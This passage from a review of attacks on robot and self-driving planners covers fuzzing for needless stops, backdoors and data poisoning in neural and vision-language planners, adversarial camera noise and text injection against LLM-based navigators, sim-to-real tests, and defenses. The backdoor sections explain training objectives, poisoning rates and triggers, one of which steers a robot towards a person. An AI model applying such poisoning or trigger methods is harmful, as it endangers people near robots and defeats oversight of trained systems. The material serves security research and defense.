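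Wan and colleagues built a program called PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. They defined overreaction by writing a rule for each of eight driving situations. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if all stationary objects are outside the lane and no other road user is about to enter it. PlanFuzz places objects at random, moves any that break the rule's conditions to the nearest permitted position, and runs the planner. If the planner stops the car anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw.

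A planner's decision to stop or go gives the search little guidance, because most arrangements of objects have no effect. PlanFuzz therefore also measures how close the planner's code came to the decision to stop. If the usable width is 2.3 metres and the car needs 2.11, narrowing the space by another 19 centimetres would have stopped it. PlanFuzz bases new arrangements on those that came closest to stopping the car, much like the evolutionary searches for dangerous drone layouts.

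Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0, and the earlier version of OpenPlanner used in Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They found seven flaws in Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Situation | Object | Effect | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Apollo and Autoware (one flaw each) |
| Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop | Autoware |
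| Changing lanes | Car following close behind | Gives up the lane change | Apollo |
| Passing a blocked lane | Object or vehicle in front of the one blocking the lane | Permanent stop | Apollo |
| Passing a blocked lane | Box off the road | Permanent stop | Apollo |
| Traffic light | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop | Apollo |
| Traffic light | Pedestrian leaving the crossing | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Apollo |
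| Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop | Apollo |

The lane-change flaw comes from a fixed threshold. Apollo treats a nearby vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. If both lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car driving right behind the Apollo car, in the middle of the original lane, has its near side 2.45 metres from the target lane's centre. Apollo therefore counts it as being in the target lane, even though it is 70 centimetres from the line between the lanes. By staying there, its driver can prevent the Apollo car from ever changing lanes.

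At a stop sign, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived first. It counted bicycles within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, so two bicycles parked beside the road made it wait forever.

PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. A version without the distance measure took about 4.5 times as long, and an ordinary testing tool found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. But Wan and colleagues started every tool from situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, which may have exaggerated its advantage.

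### How realistic are the stops?

Wan and colleagues demonstrated three of the flaws by running the complete driving software in a simulator. In the Autoware test, the car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. Autoware keeps 1.2 metres away from stationary objects, so on a 2.7-metre road the boxes can be more than 80 centimetres from the edge and still stop the car.

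They also drove a real car along a marked lane in a car park, between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, and fed the recorded laser data to Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The flaw therefore isn't limited to a simulator's perfect data. However, a person was driving, so the test didn't show the software actually stopping the car.

Wan and colleagues confirmed that all seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time, but Baidu has since released newer versions, and a redesigned Autoware for ROS 2 has replaced Autoware.AI. The 2022 results therefore can't show whether the current planners share the flaws. Only one of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The others came from safety margins and cautious rules about what other road users might do, which developers could easily have carried over into new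 code.

### Stopping too readily or too rarely

Reducing Apollo's margin from 40 centimetres to 25 would let the car pass between the two boxes, but the margin also absorbs errors. The car would have 30 centimetres to spare on each side, and a position error like the smallest in Roberts and colleagues' tests would leave only 5 to 10 centimetres on one side. A smaller margin therefore makes a roadside box less effective as an attack but a falsified position more dangerous.

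The margin a car needs around roadside objects depends on its speed. If someone steps out from behind a box, a car travelling at 2 metres per second can stop in about 1.4 metres, assuming a half-second reaction time and moderate braking. At 50 km/h it needs roughly 26 metres. Wan and colleagues suggest that a planner could accept smaller margins at low speed. The boxes would then slow the car without trapping it. They leave the design of such a rule to future work, because it would also have to account for the vehicle's size and the state of the road.

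Filtering out false detections involves a similar trade-off. A car that brakes at the first sign of an obstacle is easy to stop with a few false laser points. If it waits for five scans from a sensor that scans ten times a second, it ignores brief false signals but travels another 8 metres at 60 km/h before braking for a real obstacle. The software also needs a limit on how long it keeps track of an object it no longer detects. The tracker in Sadeghi and colleagues' tests deleted an object after one second without a detection. A longer limit would help against an attacker who hides a car, but it would also keep a false car on the list for longer.

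Stopping is not always safe either. A sudden stop on a motorway exit can cause a rear-end collision, and a stationary car outside a fire station can delay an emergency crew. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo taxi that got stuck beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Remote operators tried twice to help but made matters worse, and the trip was delayed by more than 10 minutes. Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault, because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but the cause was never confirmed.

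PlanFuzz searches only for unnecessary stops, and Sadeghi and colleagues' method searches only for crashes. A developer who used only one of them could get a better result by making the planner do worse on the other. Running both searches on the same planner at several safety margins would show how many more unnecessary stops the planner makes for each crash it avoids.

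## Are learned planners harder to mislead?

Obstacles can still mislead learned planners, and learning also gives attackers a way to change a robot's route without blocking anything. But few experiments compare learned and classical planners under the same attack, so it is hard to say which kind is more fragile overall.

Training adjusts a neural path planner until its routes resemble the good routes in a large collection of maps. Some learned planners turn a camera image directly into a steering command, while others use a neural network to speed up a conventional search.

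Xiong and Jagannathan studied two planners that combine a network with a search. In one, the network replaces RRT's random sampling by predicting the robot's next position from the map, the goal and the path so far. In the other, it estimates the remaining cost, h, for A*. Both searches stop near the goal or at a step limit and return a path to the last position reached, even if that is far from the goal. A* is also no longer guaranteed to find a lowest-cost path, because the network's estimate can exceed the true remaining cost.

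A learned planner still has to go around a blocked doorway, and it can't find a shorter detour than ordinary A* does on the same map. A robot that steers by camera alone has no cost map where an attacker could plant a false obstacle, but a real crate still blocks its way.

Changes that leave the best route open can still mislead a learned planner. An obstacle off that route doesn't change the path A* returns, but a network takes the whole map as input, so a mark in a far corner can affect its output.

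### Hidden triggers in neural path planners

Xiong and Jagannathan exploited this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker describes the behaviour with three operators. "Reach" means the robot enters a region at some point during a given period, "avoid" means it stays out, and "stay" means it remains inside throughout.

Each operator has a score that is positive when the path meets the condition. For "stay", the score is

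−max P(s)

where P(s) is the distance from position s to the region's boundary, counted as negative inside the region. If the robot is 30 centimetres inside at one step, 10 inside at the next and 20 outside at the third, the maximum is 20 and the score is −20. Training then changes the network so that the third position moves inwards. (The published formula for "reach" is positive when the robot is outside the region at some step. This is presumably a misprint, since training on it wouldn't send the robot to the region.)

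Xiong and Jagannathan combined the operators to specify four behaviours. "Trap" keeps the robot in one area, "Misguide" sends it to a chosen place, "Branch" makes it visit one of two pairs of places, and "Waste Energy" sends it back and forth between two distant areas. They added an "avoid" condition for obstacles so that the robot could carry out each behaviour.

An attacker who controls the training can plant a backdoor by minimizing

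normal error − λ × backdoor score

where the normal error measures how far the planner's routes on unaltered maps differ from the examples, the backdoor score comes from maps with the trigger, and λ sets the weight of the attacker's aim. An attacker without that control can compute paths that show the unwanted behaviour and slip them into the training data. Poisoning 5 percent of the data was enough. That is a small share but a large number, since the full set of two-dimensional training examples had 95 million paths.

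The tests used artificial two- and three-dimensional maps, and maps made from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead videos of moving people and vehicles. The table shows how often the trigger produced the planted behaviour on maps outside the training set, and how much longer the planner's routes became on maps without the trigger. Each number is an average over the four behaviours.

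| Planner | Maps | Trigger rate, controlled training | Trigger rate, poisoned data | Longer normal routes, controlled training | Longer normal routes, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRT with network | Artificial, 2D | 98.73% | 98.01% | 0.77% | 2.95% |
| RRT with network | Drone videos | 96.55% | 95.69% | 2.31% | 2.75% |
| RRT with network | Artificial, 3D | 95.55% | 94.59% | 2.99% | 3.23% |
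| A* with network | Artificial, 2D | 96.16% | 96.06% | 0.53% | 0.54% |
| A* with network | Drone videos | 97.05% | 94.44% | 2.72% | 2.75% |

The backdoors also made the planners explore 2 to 7 percent more steps on normal maps. A user would hardly notice such small changes, especially without an untampered copy to compare it with. Square, circular and triangular triggers worked about equally well.

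Xiong and Jagannathan tried to remove the "Branch" backdoor by training the planners further on clean data, but the trigger still worked 85 to 92 percent of the time. They could reconstruct triggers by searching for the pattern that best produced a suspected behaviour, but this requires the defender to guess the behaviour first.

They placed the triggers directly in the map data, so the results don't show whether a robot's sensors would record a small physical object accurately enough for it to work as a trigger. They also didn't run ordinary A* on the maps with triggers, though a small square away from its route would not have affected it.

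### Triggers on the floor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested a backdoor on a physical TurtleBot3. The robot's controller used a camera and a laser scanner and was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and is rewarded for good results. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. Depending on the backdoor, the patch was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight ahead, even towards an obstacle.

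The attacker could control what the camera saw but not the laser readings, which varied from trip to trip. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the controller on many versions of the patch, produced by a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise). They also placed patches only in the 5 percent of training steps that most influenced learning.

With the patch on the floor, the robot carried out the planted behaviour in 83.5 percent of trials. Three older methods succeeded in 21.3 to 57.0 percent, and a version of the new method with a single fixed patch succeeded in 43.4 percent. Without a patch, the tampered controller reached the goal in 89.1 percent of trials, and a clean one did so in 91.1 percent. With a second learning algorithm, the attack succeeded 76.3 percent of the time.

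The collisions happened even though the laser readings were correct. A conventional cost map built from the same readings would have marked the obstacle as occupied, but in the trained network the patch overrode them. However, the controller's inputs and reward did not include the goal. The reward favoured driving fast and keeping clear of obstacles, so the experiment tested obstacle avoidance more than route planning.

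The attack also requires more access than Huang and colleagues claim. They describe an attacker who can only add patches to some training images, but the attacker must also control the training program, because their procedure includes separate training steps that push the network towards the attacker's chosen command.

A trigger can come from touch as well as from camera images. In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used the pattern of forces on a robot's feet as it walked over a patch of small stones or low spikes. They planted this trigger in a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text) that chose waypoints for a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1. When the robot walked over the patch, the model chose waypoints that led towards a blue cylinder representing a person.

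Walls and stumbles also produce irregular forces, so Zhang and colleagues included these in the training data as harmless examples. In the test, the trigger worked in 76.25 percent of cases, while 7.5 percent of harmless bumps set off the attack by mistake. During ordinary walking, the model behaved normally in 98.75 percent of cases. This was an offline test of the model's choices, so it doesn't show how often the robot would have reached the person.

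*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports that altering five training episodes, a tenth of the total, was enough to plant a backdoor in a robot arm. When a common workshop object was in view, the arm dropped the item it was lifting. Without that object in view, it completed up to ten out of ten trials.

Other training attacks damage the robot's ordinary behaviour without a trigger. In experiments summarized by Duckietown, a platform for robotics education, altered images made a simulated lane-following robot drive in circles, and tampering with its rewards made it drive the wrong way along the road. Routine testing would probably reveal such faults but could easily miss a backdoor.

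### Misleading a network without tampering with it

An attacker can also change the network's inputs while the robot is moving, without altering the network itself. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) did this to four driving planners, including DiffusionDrive, which uses a diffusion model. All four start from a fixed set of candidate trajectories, score them with a network that processes camera images, and choose the highest-scoring one. Three of the planners have between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates.

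Suppose a learned planner scores a safe trajectory 0.52 and one that hits the car ahead 0.50. A change in the image that shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.02 makes the planner choose the collision. OpenPlanner, the shuttle software discussed in the previous section, also picks from a set of candidates, but it scores them with explicit rules. Two of the four planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked estimate collision risk, but they do so from the same image features they use to choose a trajectory, so one altered image can corrupt both. None of the four checks the chosen trajectory geometrically.

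The attacker knew everything about the network and changed each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The planners then caused collisions in 25.8 to 50.7 percent of scenarios, depending on the planner. The images came from recorded drives. Computing the change for one image took one to two seconds, but a moving car's camera delivers images much faster, so this version of the attack would be difficult to carry out live.

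In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that follow written directions through scanned buildings. Their method had no access to the network's internals. It added smooth noise, which looks like haze or dust on the lens, to every camera image and measured how the system's choices changed. It then kept the most disruptive patterns, combined and altered them, and tried again. An attack counted as successful if the system followed a direction correctly without the noise but failed with it.

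| System | Tuned grainy noise | AdvNav |
|---|---|---|
| HAMT, a trained navigation network | 19.10% | 49.70% |
| MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | 58.76% | 65.96% |
| MapGPT with GPT-4V | 76.92% | 87.30% |

MapGPT uses a general-purpose model to choose each move. Grainy noise alone made it fail most of the time, so much of its weakness seems to be a general difficulty with poor images. Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran a random search, a control that several obstacle studies lack. In a smaller test on HAMT, random search succeeded 23.40 percent of the time, while the full method, which guides the search, succeeded about twice as often, at 47.87 percent.

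The attacker still needs a lot of access. It has to alter the camera feed, see the probability of each possible move and learn how far from the goal the system stopped. It may also need up to 200 rehearsals of the same trip (20 rounds with 10 noise patterns each). An attacker with a copy of A* and the map can work out a detour without observing the robot. In this respect, a learned planner can be harder to attack, at least for someone without a copy of the network.

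Some attacks need no access to the camera feed. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) describes patterned patches attached to the objects a robot was looking for. The patches reduced navigation success by 22.39 percent on average. The survey by Li and colleagues describes JackZebra, in which patterns on an attacker's vehicle steer a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses.

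Written directions are another input that an attacker can change. According to the same survey, Wen and colleagues inserted or swapped text in the directions given to navigation systems based on GPT-3, GPT-4 and LLaMA. Performance fell significantly, and most errors occurred at intersections and other places where the directions were ambiguous. A conventional planner receives its goal as coordinates, so this attack would have to target whatever program converts the directions into a goal.

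The attacker can also use learning. *White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots* (Rano and Christensen, 2023) presents two versions of the attack mentioned earlier, in which one robot disturbs another's sensor readings. In the white-box version, the attacker has a full model of how the two robots interact and computes its movements in advance. In the black-box version, it has no such model and learns by reinforcement how to react to the other robot. Both attackers found successful attacks. These attacks rely on the victim reacting to nearby objects, which both programmed and learned controllers do.

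### Comparisons under the same attack

None of the experiments on hidden triggers, altered images or written directions included the same test on a classical planner. For hidden triggers, a fully equivalent test is impossible because ordinary A* has no training to corrupt. No one appears to have run Szvoren and colleagues' brute-force obstacle search on a learned planner either, although this would only require replacing A* in the search loop.

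Tang and colleagues tested learned models and classical planners with the same methods of placing cubes. With three cubes placed by heat map, the learned models succeeded less often than the classical planners. But they also did much worse with randomly placed cubes, so part of the gap probably reflects weaker performance in general.

Unfamiliar obstacles can impair a learned planner even without an attacker. *CARE* (2025) tested NoMaD and ViNT, two learned systems that navigate by camera. Each reached its goal in all ten trials in familiar surroundings but did worse when unfamiliar obstacles were added. A fair comparison would therefore need to test each planner under three conditions: no added obstacle, a random one, and one chosen by the attacker.

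The models in these attacks are also getting old. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and newer models may cope better with haze or a blocked path. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) examined 50 navigation trips and found 66 occasions when the system dealt with a problem. In 27 of them, its first response was to adjust its approach to a blocked path. The audit didn't test whether these adjustments worked better than carrying on as before. The trips also involved no attacker, so nobody was choosing obstacles to defeat the adjustments.

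## How far do simulated attacks predict what happens to physical robots?

Most of the attacks described so far ran in simulation, and the few tests on physical robots usually used a different robot and location from the simulation. Those tests show that an attack can work on hardware, but not how well the simulation predicted its effect. Studies of a model car, a drone and a walking robot come closer to measuring this. The car and walking robot results suggest that simulation predicts fairly well whether a disturbance will make a robot fail, but the car results show that it predicts the severity of the failure less well. None of the three studies measured the delay that an obstacle attack causes.

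### Three kinds of physical test

The easiest physical test is to give a real robot a false map entry, as Szvoren and colleagues did. This tests the planner, the local planner and the robot's movement, but not whether an attacker could get into the software or whether the robot's sensors would correct the map. A laser beam that passes through the false obstacle might mark its cells as free again.

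In a harder test, the experimenter puts a real box at the position computed by the attack program, and the robot has to detect it with real sensors. Measurement errors now matter, because the box may appear larger, smaller or slightly displaced on the robot's map. Tang and colleagues tested their attack this way, with the boxes fixed rigidly so that they wouldn't shift between trials. An attacker in a hurry might place a box less accurately.

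The hardest test is to deceive a sensor from a distance. The attacker has to aim at a moving robot, and the false signal has to get past any filtering before it can affect the route. In an early example mentioned by Szvoren and colleagues, Clark and colleagues redirected a vehicle by manipulating its ultrasonic collision sensors. Such a test can still leave out the planner, as the laser attacks at 60 km/h did, and its result may not apply to other sensor models.

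### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison needs normal and attacked runs both in simulation and on the physical robot. The simulated and physical runs must use the same layout, start, goal, planner settings, obstacle and measure of damage.

Suppose a trip takes 40 seconds in simulation and 50 on the physical robot, and an attack raises these times to 60 and 75. The attack adds 20 seconds in simulation and 25 on the physical robot, but both are increases of 50 percent. The simulation predicted the attack's relative effect exactly, and the added delay is longer on the physical robot only because that robot is slower. Without timing trips in both settings with no attack, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the robot was slower or the attack had a stronger effect on it.

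Some differences will remain however carefully the experimenter matches the two sides:

- **Sensing noise.** Physical sensors miss surfaces and report some that aren't there.
- **Localization.** A simulator can give the robot its exact position, whereas a physical robot has to estimate it.
- **Dynamics.** Wheels slip, legs stumble and motors respond late.
- **Computing delay.** The robot's own computer may be slower than the one that runs the simulator.

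Computing delay matters especially for the brute-force attack. If each test run of A* takes 60 milliseconds instead of the 20 in the earlier example, the robot will have driven almost a third of its route, rather than a tenth, before the obstacle appears, and it will have passed more of the best positions for the obstacle.

Szvoren et al. and Tang et al. each changed both the robot and its surroundings between simulation and hardware, so their results can't show how accurate the simulations were. Both teams could have made a closer comparison with little extra work. Szvoren et al. could have simulated a Go1 crossing copies of the three test areas. Tang et al. already had a digital model of their physical workspace, so they could have run hundreds of simulated attempts with the same arm and boxes.

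### A model car and its digital copy

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale physical car with a simulated copy. Both drove around an 11-metre track, the physical car at up to 5 km/h. The team built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate. They tested three neural networks for steering. Each had one version trained on 30 simulated laps and another on 30 physical laps, and all six versions could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

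The team then disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, this made 285 settings, and the car drove one lap per setting in each environment. A separate set of 36 settings used an adversarial pattern, a fixed image added to every camera frame to push the steering left or right. The table shows how often the car left the track and couldn't return.

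| Disturbance | Settings | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 6 | 8 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 28 | 22 |

The simulator greatly underestimated failures from blur and lighting, but its failure totals for the other ordinary disturbances were close to the physical ones. Similar totals can come from different settings failing, so Stocco and colleagues also compared the settings one by one. They gave each lap a severity score, which was higher if the car couldn't return to the track or left it early in the lap. The scores were identical in 165 of the 285 settings, or 58 percent. The physical car did worse in 76 and the simulated car in 44.

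This standard is strict, because two failures match only if they are of the same type and happen in the same fifth of the lap. The published counts imply that in about 85 percent of settings, the simulated and physical runs matched on whether the car left the track at all. Two unrelated sets of results with the same failure rates would match about 59 percent of the time, so the simulator did predict failures, though not perfectly. The car failed only on the physical track in about 25 settings and only in simulation in about 18.

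Some of the disagreement may be random. A car close to its limit might complete one lap and fail the next, but the team drove only one lap per setting in each environment. Repeating some of the simulated laps would have shown how often the same setting gave the same result in simulation.

The adversarial pattern was less effective on the physical car. It made the car leave the track at least briefly in 32 of 36 simulated settings but in only 22 physical ones. One network, Chauffeur, failed in 8 of its 12 simulated settings and in none of the physical ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that physical camera images are noisier and more varied, which weakens a fixed pattern. But the attack also differed slightly between the two environments, because the method computes the pattern from the network's own training images, and each environment had different ones.

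They conclude that developers can reliably test this kind of attack in simulation alone, since the physical car did no worse than the simulated one in any setting. However, there is little evidence that a network that withstands the attack in simulation will also withstand it on hardware, because the simulated car withstood the attack in only four settings, all with the same network.

The study also found that, in normal driving, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the physical track were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position on the track differed. The physical car drove less smoothly, with sharper corrections, perhaps because its steering mechanism responded with a delay that the simulator left out. An experimenter who compared only the networks' outputs would have overestimated the simulation's accuracy. Tests of a path planner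 could have the same problem if the planner returns the same route in both environments but the physical robot follows it less closely.

Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict which settings that succeeded in simulation would fail on the physical car. They selected the settings where the network had been most uncertain in simulation. Testing the 42 settings selected this way, out of 86, would have found 21 of the 25 physical failures, whereas 42 chosen at random would have found about 12. They put the time saved at almost 13 hours, but skipping the other 44 tests, at five minutes each, would save less than four hours.

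### Reconstructing a drone flight

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, started with a physical flight and tried to reproduce it in simulation. A drone flew about 20 metres across an empty car park and avoided a cargo container in the middle. Their program, Surrealist, which later became the baseline in the drone-testing competition, received the flight log but not the container's size or position. It placed a box in the simulator and kept adjusting it to make the simulated path more like the real one.

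The team ran this search ten times from each of two starting positions. On average, the largest distance between the two paths fell from 6.87 to 1.14 metres for one starting position and from 2.25 to 1.05 metres for the other. Most of the remaining difference may be unavoidable. When the distances were added up along the path, repeated simulations of an identical layout differed from one another by about as much as the best simulated flights differed from the physical one.

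This is good evidence that the simulator can produce a realistic route around an obstacle, but weaker evidence that it can predict one, because the program already had the correct path and chose the box to fit it. In the best run, the program started with a 3-metre cube and made it 5.8 metres tall, while the actual container was 2.5 metres tall and 12 metres long. The wrongly shaped box may have compensated for errors elsewhere in the simulation. Khatiri and colleagues knew the container's dimensions, so they could easily have simulated a box of that size and checked whether the drone took the same route.

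The team also used the program to search for dangerous layouts by adding a second box. The drone crashed in about a quarter of the simulations of the worst layouts and often came within 1.5 metres of a box in the others. The search began with a simulated flight, and the team reports no physical flights with the resulting layouts, so the experiment doesn't show how often simulated crashes would also happen to a physical drone.

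Measuring a crash rate would take many flights. If a layout causes a crash in a quarter of simulations, a single safe physical flight is little evidence that the simulator is wrong, because the drone would get through safely three times out of four even if the simulator were perfect. It would take 11 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash.

Some more recent test generators also use simulation to confirm the dangers they find. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* describes the overall winner of the 2025 drone-testing competitions, which uses a simplified simulator to find dangerous layouts about ten times faster, then checks them in a more detailed simulator. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports that a similar search found critical failures of ANYmal, a four-legged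 robot made by ANYbotics. The paper lists replicating real-world tests in simulation as future work.

### The same attack on a simulated and a physical walking robot

The closest match between simulation and hardware comes from an attack on a robot's balance. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used ANYmal, attacking its walking controller, a neural network that turns speed commands and sensor data into leg movements. A version of this controller had helped a team win an underground robotics competition, and it rarely failed in ordinary use.

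The attack was a second neural network, trained in simulation to make the robot fall. It altered the speed commands and added small errors to the robot's estimate of its orientation. Shi and colleagues limited how large these changes could be and how quickly they could vary. They then ran the same attack on the simulated and physical robots on flat ground.

Neither robot fell with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees, but both lost their balance when the errors reached up to 3 degrees, though the team stopped the physical run early to protect the hardware. Even without an attacker, the robot's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor.

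The simulated and physical results agreed again after the team retrained the controller to resist such attacks. A newly trained attack with errors of up to 5 degrees failed both in simulation and on the physical robot.

This is impressive agreement, but the comparison is coarse. The published result would look the same if the simulated robot started to fall at 2.1 degrees and the physical one at 2.9. The physical test also left out the forces that the simulated attacker could apply to the robot's feet, because the team couldn't reproduce them accurately on hardware.

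The attack may have carried over so well because it responded to the robot's movements 50 times a second. If the physical robot leaned slightly more than the simulated one, the attack could adjust. A fixed pattern on a camera image or a box on the floor can't. For the same reason, Vemprala and Kapoor's pursuing drone might work well outside simulation.

### Does route geometry carry over better than timing?

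In theory, the length of a detour is the easiest effect to predict. Given the same map, start, goal and settings, A* returns the same route on a physical robot as in a simulator, so a false obstacle that adds 12 metres to the route in simulation also adds 12 metres on the physical robot's map. Travel time is harder to predict because it also depends on the robot's dynamics and, if the obstacle appears during the trip, on computing delay. Attacks on sensors should be even harder to predict because light, surfaces and electronics all affect them.

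The evidence fits this order only loosely. Khatiri and colleagues reproduced the shape of a route to within about a metre, but only after fitting the obstacle to that route. Stocco and colleagues found large errors for blur and lighting, which supports the concern about sensors, but much smaller ones for noise and lower image quality. Their car followed a fixed track, so it had no choice of route. Shi and colleagues' attack depended on precise timing and still worked on hardware. None of the three compared the length of a detour with the time it added, so the advantage of geometry remains a reasonable expectation that they didn't test.

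Even when only geometry matters, a robot's route can be hard to predict if a gap is barely wide enough. In the earlier corridor example, the parcel robot could pass through a gap of 50 centimetres but not one of 40. If sensor noise fills one extra 5-centimetre cell on each side of the wider gap, the gap shrinks to 40 centimetres on the robot's map, and the physical robot has to take a detour that the simulated robot avoided. A tester could look for such cases by repeating each simulation with the obstacle slightly larger and slightly smaller, then running the physical robot on the layouts where the route changes.

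## What makes a planner harder to disrupt?

Each defense works against only some attacks. Message authentication can keep a false obstacle off the cost map, but it can't stop an attacker from putting a crate in the corridor. An unpredictable route may help against the crate, but not against malicious software that can read the route. Most defenses also make the robot slower or less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

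### Keeping false obstacles off the map

With message authentication, each program attaches a code to its messages, computed from the message and a secret key. The receiving program checks the code and rejects any message that someone has altered or sent without the key. ROS 2 supports this, along with rules about which program may send which kind of message, but leaves both off by default. Using them takes some computing time, and someone has to manage the keys.

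Authentication might have stopped the simulated version of Szvoren and colleagues' attack, which ran as an extra ROS program and would have needed a key to change the map. It would not have stopped the physical version, which ran inside the global planner and so would have had the planner's key. An attacker who delays position messages, as in Roberts and colleagues' tests on a shuttle, can leave their authentication codes valid, so the receiver also has to check when each message was sent.

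The robot can also correct the map with its own sensors. Nav2 can clear a recorded obstacle when a laser beam passes through its position. Otherwise, the marked cell stays occupied until something explicitly clears the cost map, as Nav2 developer Steve Macenski explained in answer to a question from Rayen (2023), *Obstacle layer in the layered costmap*.

According to Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, clearing is off by default for each sensor and has a default range of 3 metres when switched on. By default, beams that never return clear nothing, so in a hall larger than the scanner's range, a false obstacle can stay on the map even right in front of the robot. Even with clearing on and a range of 10 metres, a user in *Obstacle and voxel layer not raytracing free space properly* moved a cylinder around a simulated room and some of its old positions stayed on the map.

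A false obstacle may also be in a layer that the sensors don't update. When Nav2 combines the obstacle layer with the rest of the cost map, it keeps the higher value for each cell by default. If the stored floor plan gives a cell a cost of 254 and the laser finds it free, the cell stays at 254. The operator can let the laser overwrite the floor plan, but then the laser may erase a glass wall it can't detect.

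The 3-metre range matters because a false obstacle can keep the robot too far away to clear it. In the earlier example of a wall with two gaps 10 metres apart, the robot starts 5 metres in front of the first gap. If a false obstacle closes that gap on the map, the robot heads for the second one, never comes within 4.4 metres of the first, and drives 22.4 metres instead of 10.

The robot could instead drive 2 metres towards the first gap and check it. This saves the 12.4-metre detour if the obstacle is false and adds only 1.3 metres to the trip if it is real. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the obstacle is false is more than about 9 percent.

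### Trajectories that expose a false position

A second sensor can expose a false reading if the attacker hasn't falsified its readings too, but the robot needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If a car brakes when either its camera or its LiDAR detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by making one of them register an obstacle that isn't there. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, hiding an object from one can cause a crash. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe the fragility of systems that combine several kinds of sensor as an overlooked problem.

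The choice of trajectory can make this kind of check more effective. *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks* (Liu, Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves this for a robot with two sensors. One is a satellite receiver that gives the robot's position, and the other measures radio signal strength, which indicates its distance from a base station. The attacker knows the planned trajectory and can falsify the satellite position and the robot's acceleration commands, but not the radio reading.

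If the robot had only the satellite receiver, the attacker could send it anywhere and report the planned position. The radio reading prevents this, because the robot's true distance from the station must match the planned distance at every moment. But the attacker can still move the robot around a circle centred on the station. If the robot should be 50 metres east of the station and the attacker has steered it 50 metres north, both sensors give the expected readings, although the robot is 71 metres from where it should be.

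The defense is to use up the acceleration that the attacker needs for this sideways movement. Suppose the robot's maximum acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, and the plan starts with an acceleration of 0.6 directly away from the station. The attacker has to match the 0.6 to keep the distance from the station correct, which leaves at most √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 for pushing the robot sideways. If the plan uses the full 1, the attacker has no acceleration left for pushing it sideways.

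Liu and colleagues prove that a trajectory is secure only if the acceleration at every moment is

u = ± u_max × p / |p|

where u_max is the maximum acceleration and p is the robot's position relative to the station. In other words, the robot always accelerates as hard as it can, directly towards the station or directly away from it. It also must never pass through the station itself. Near-maximum acceleration is not enough, since using 99 percent still leaves the attacker 14 percent for a sideways push.

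Under this rule, a robot that starts at rest can move only along the straight line through its position and the station, and only on its own side of the station. It can't turn to avoid an obstacle or reach a door off that line.

In a simulated example, the secure trajectory took 3.84 units of time. The fastest took 1.5, but an attacker could push the robot 8.49 units of distance off course. These figures don't fit the stated maximum acceleration of 1. With that limit, the robot can't reach the destination in 1.5 units of time, and an attacker could push it at most 2.25 units off course in that time. The proof doesn't depend on this example, but it remains unclear how much longer a secure trajectory takes.

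The proof also assumes noiseless sensors. Liu and colleagues point out that noise makes undetectable attacks easier, because an attacker can hide small deviations in it. Signal strength is a particularly noisy measure of distance indoors, where walls and people weaken the signal.

### Unpredictable routes

An attacker who places a crate in advance has to predict which way the robot will go. Suppose the robot can take a route of length 10 or one of length 12, and the attacker can block one of them. If the robot has chosen the blocked route, a penalty of 10 is added to its trip. The table gives the route length plus any penalty.

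| Robot's choice | Attacker blocks the short route | Attacker blocks the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 20 | 10 |
| Long route | 12 | 22 |

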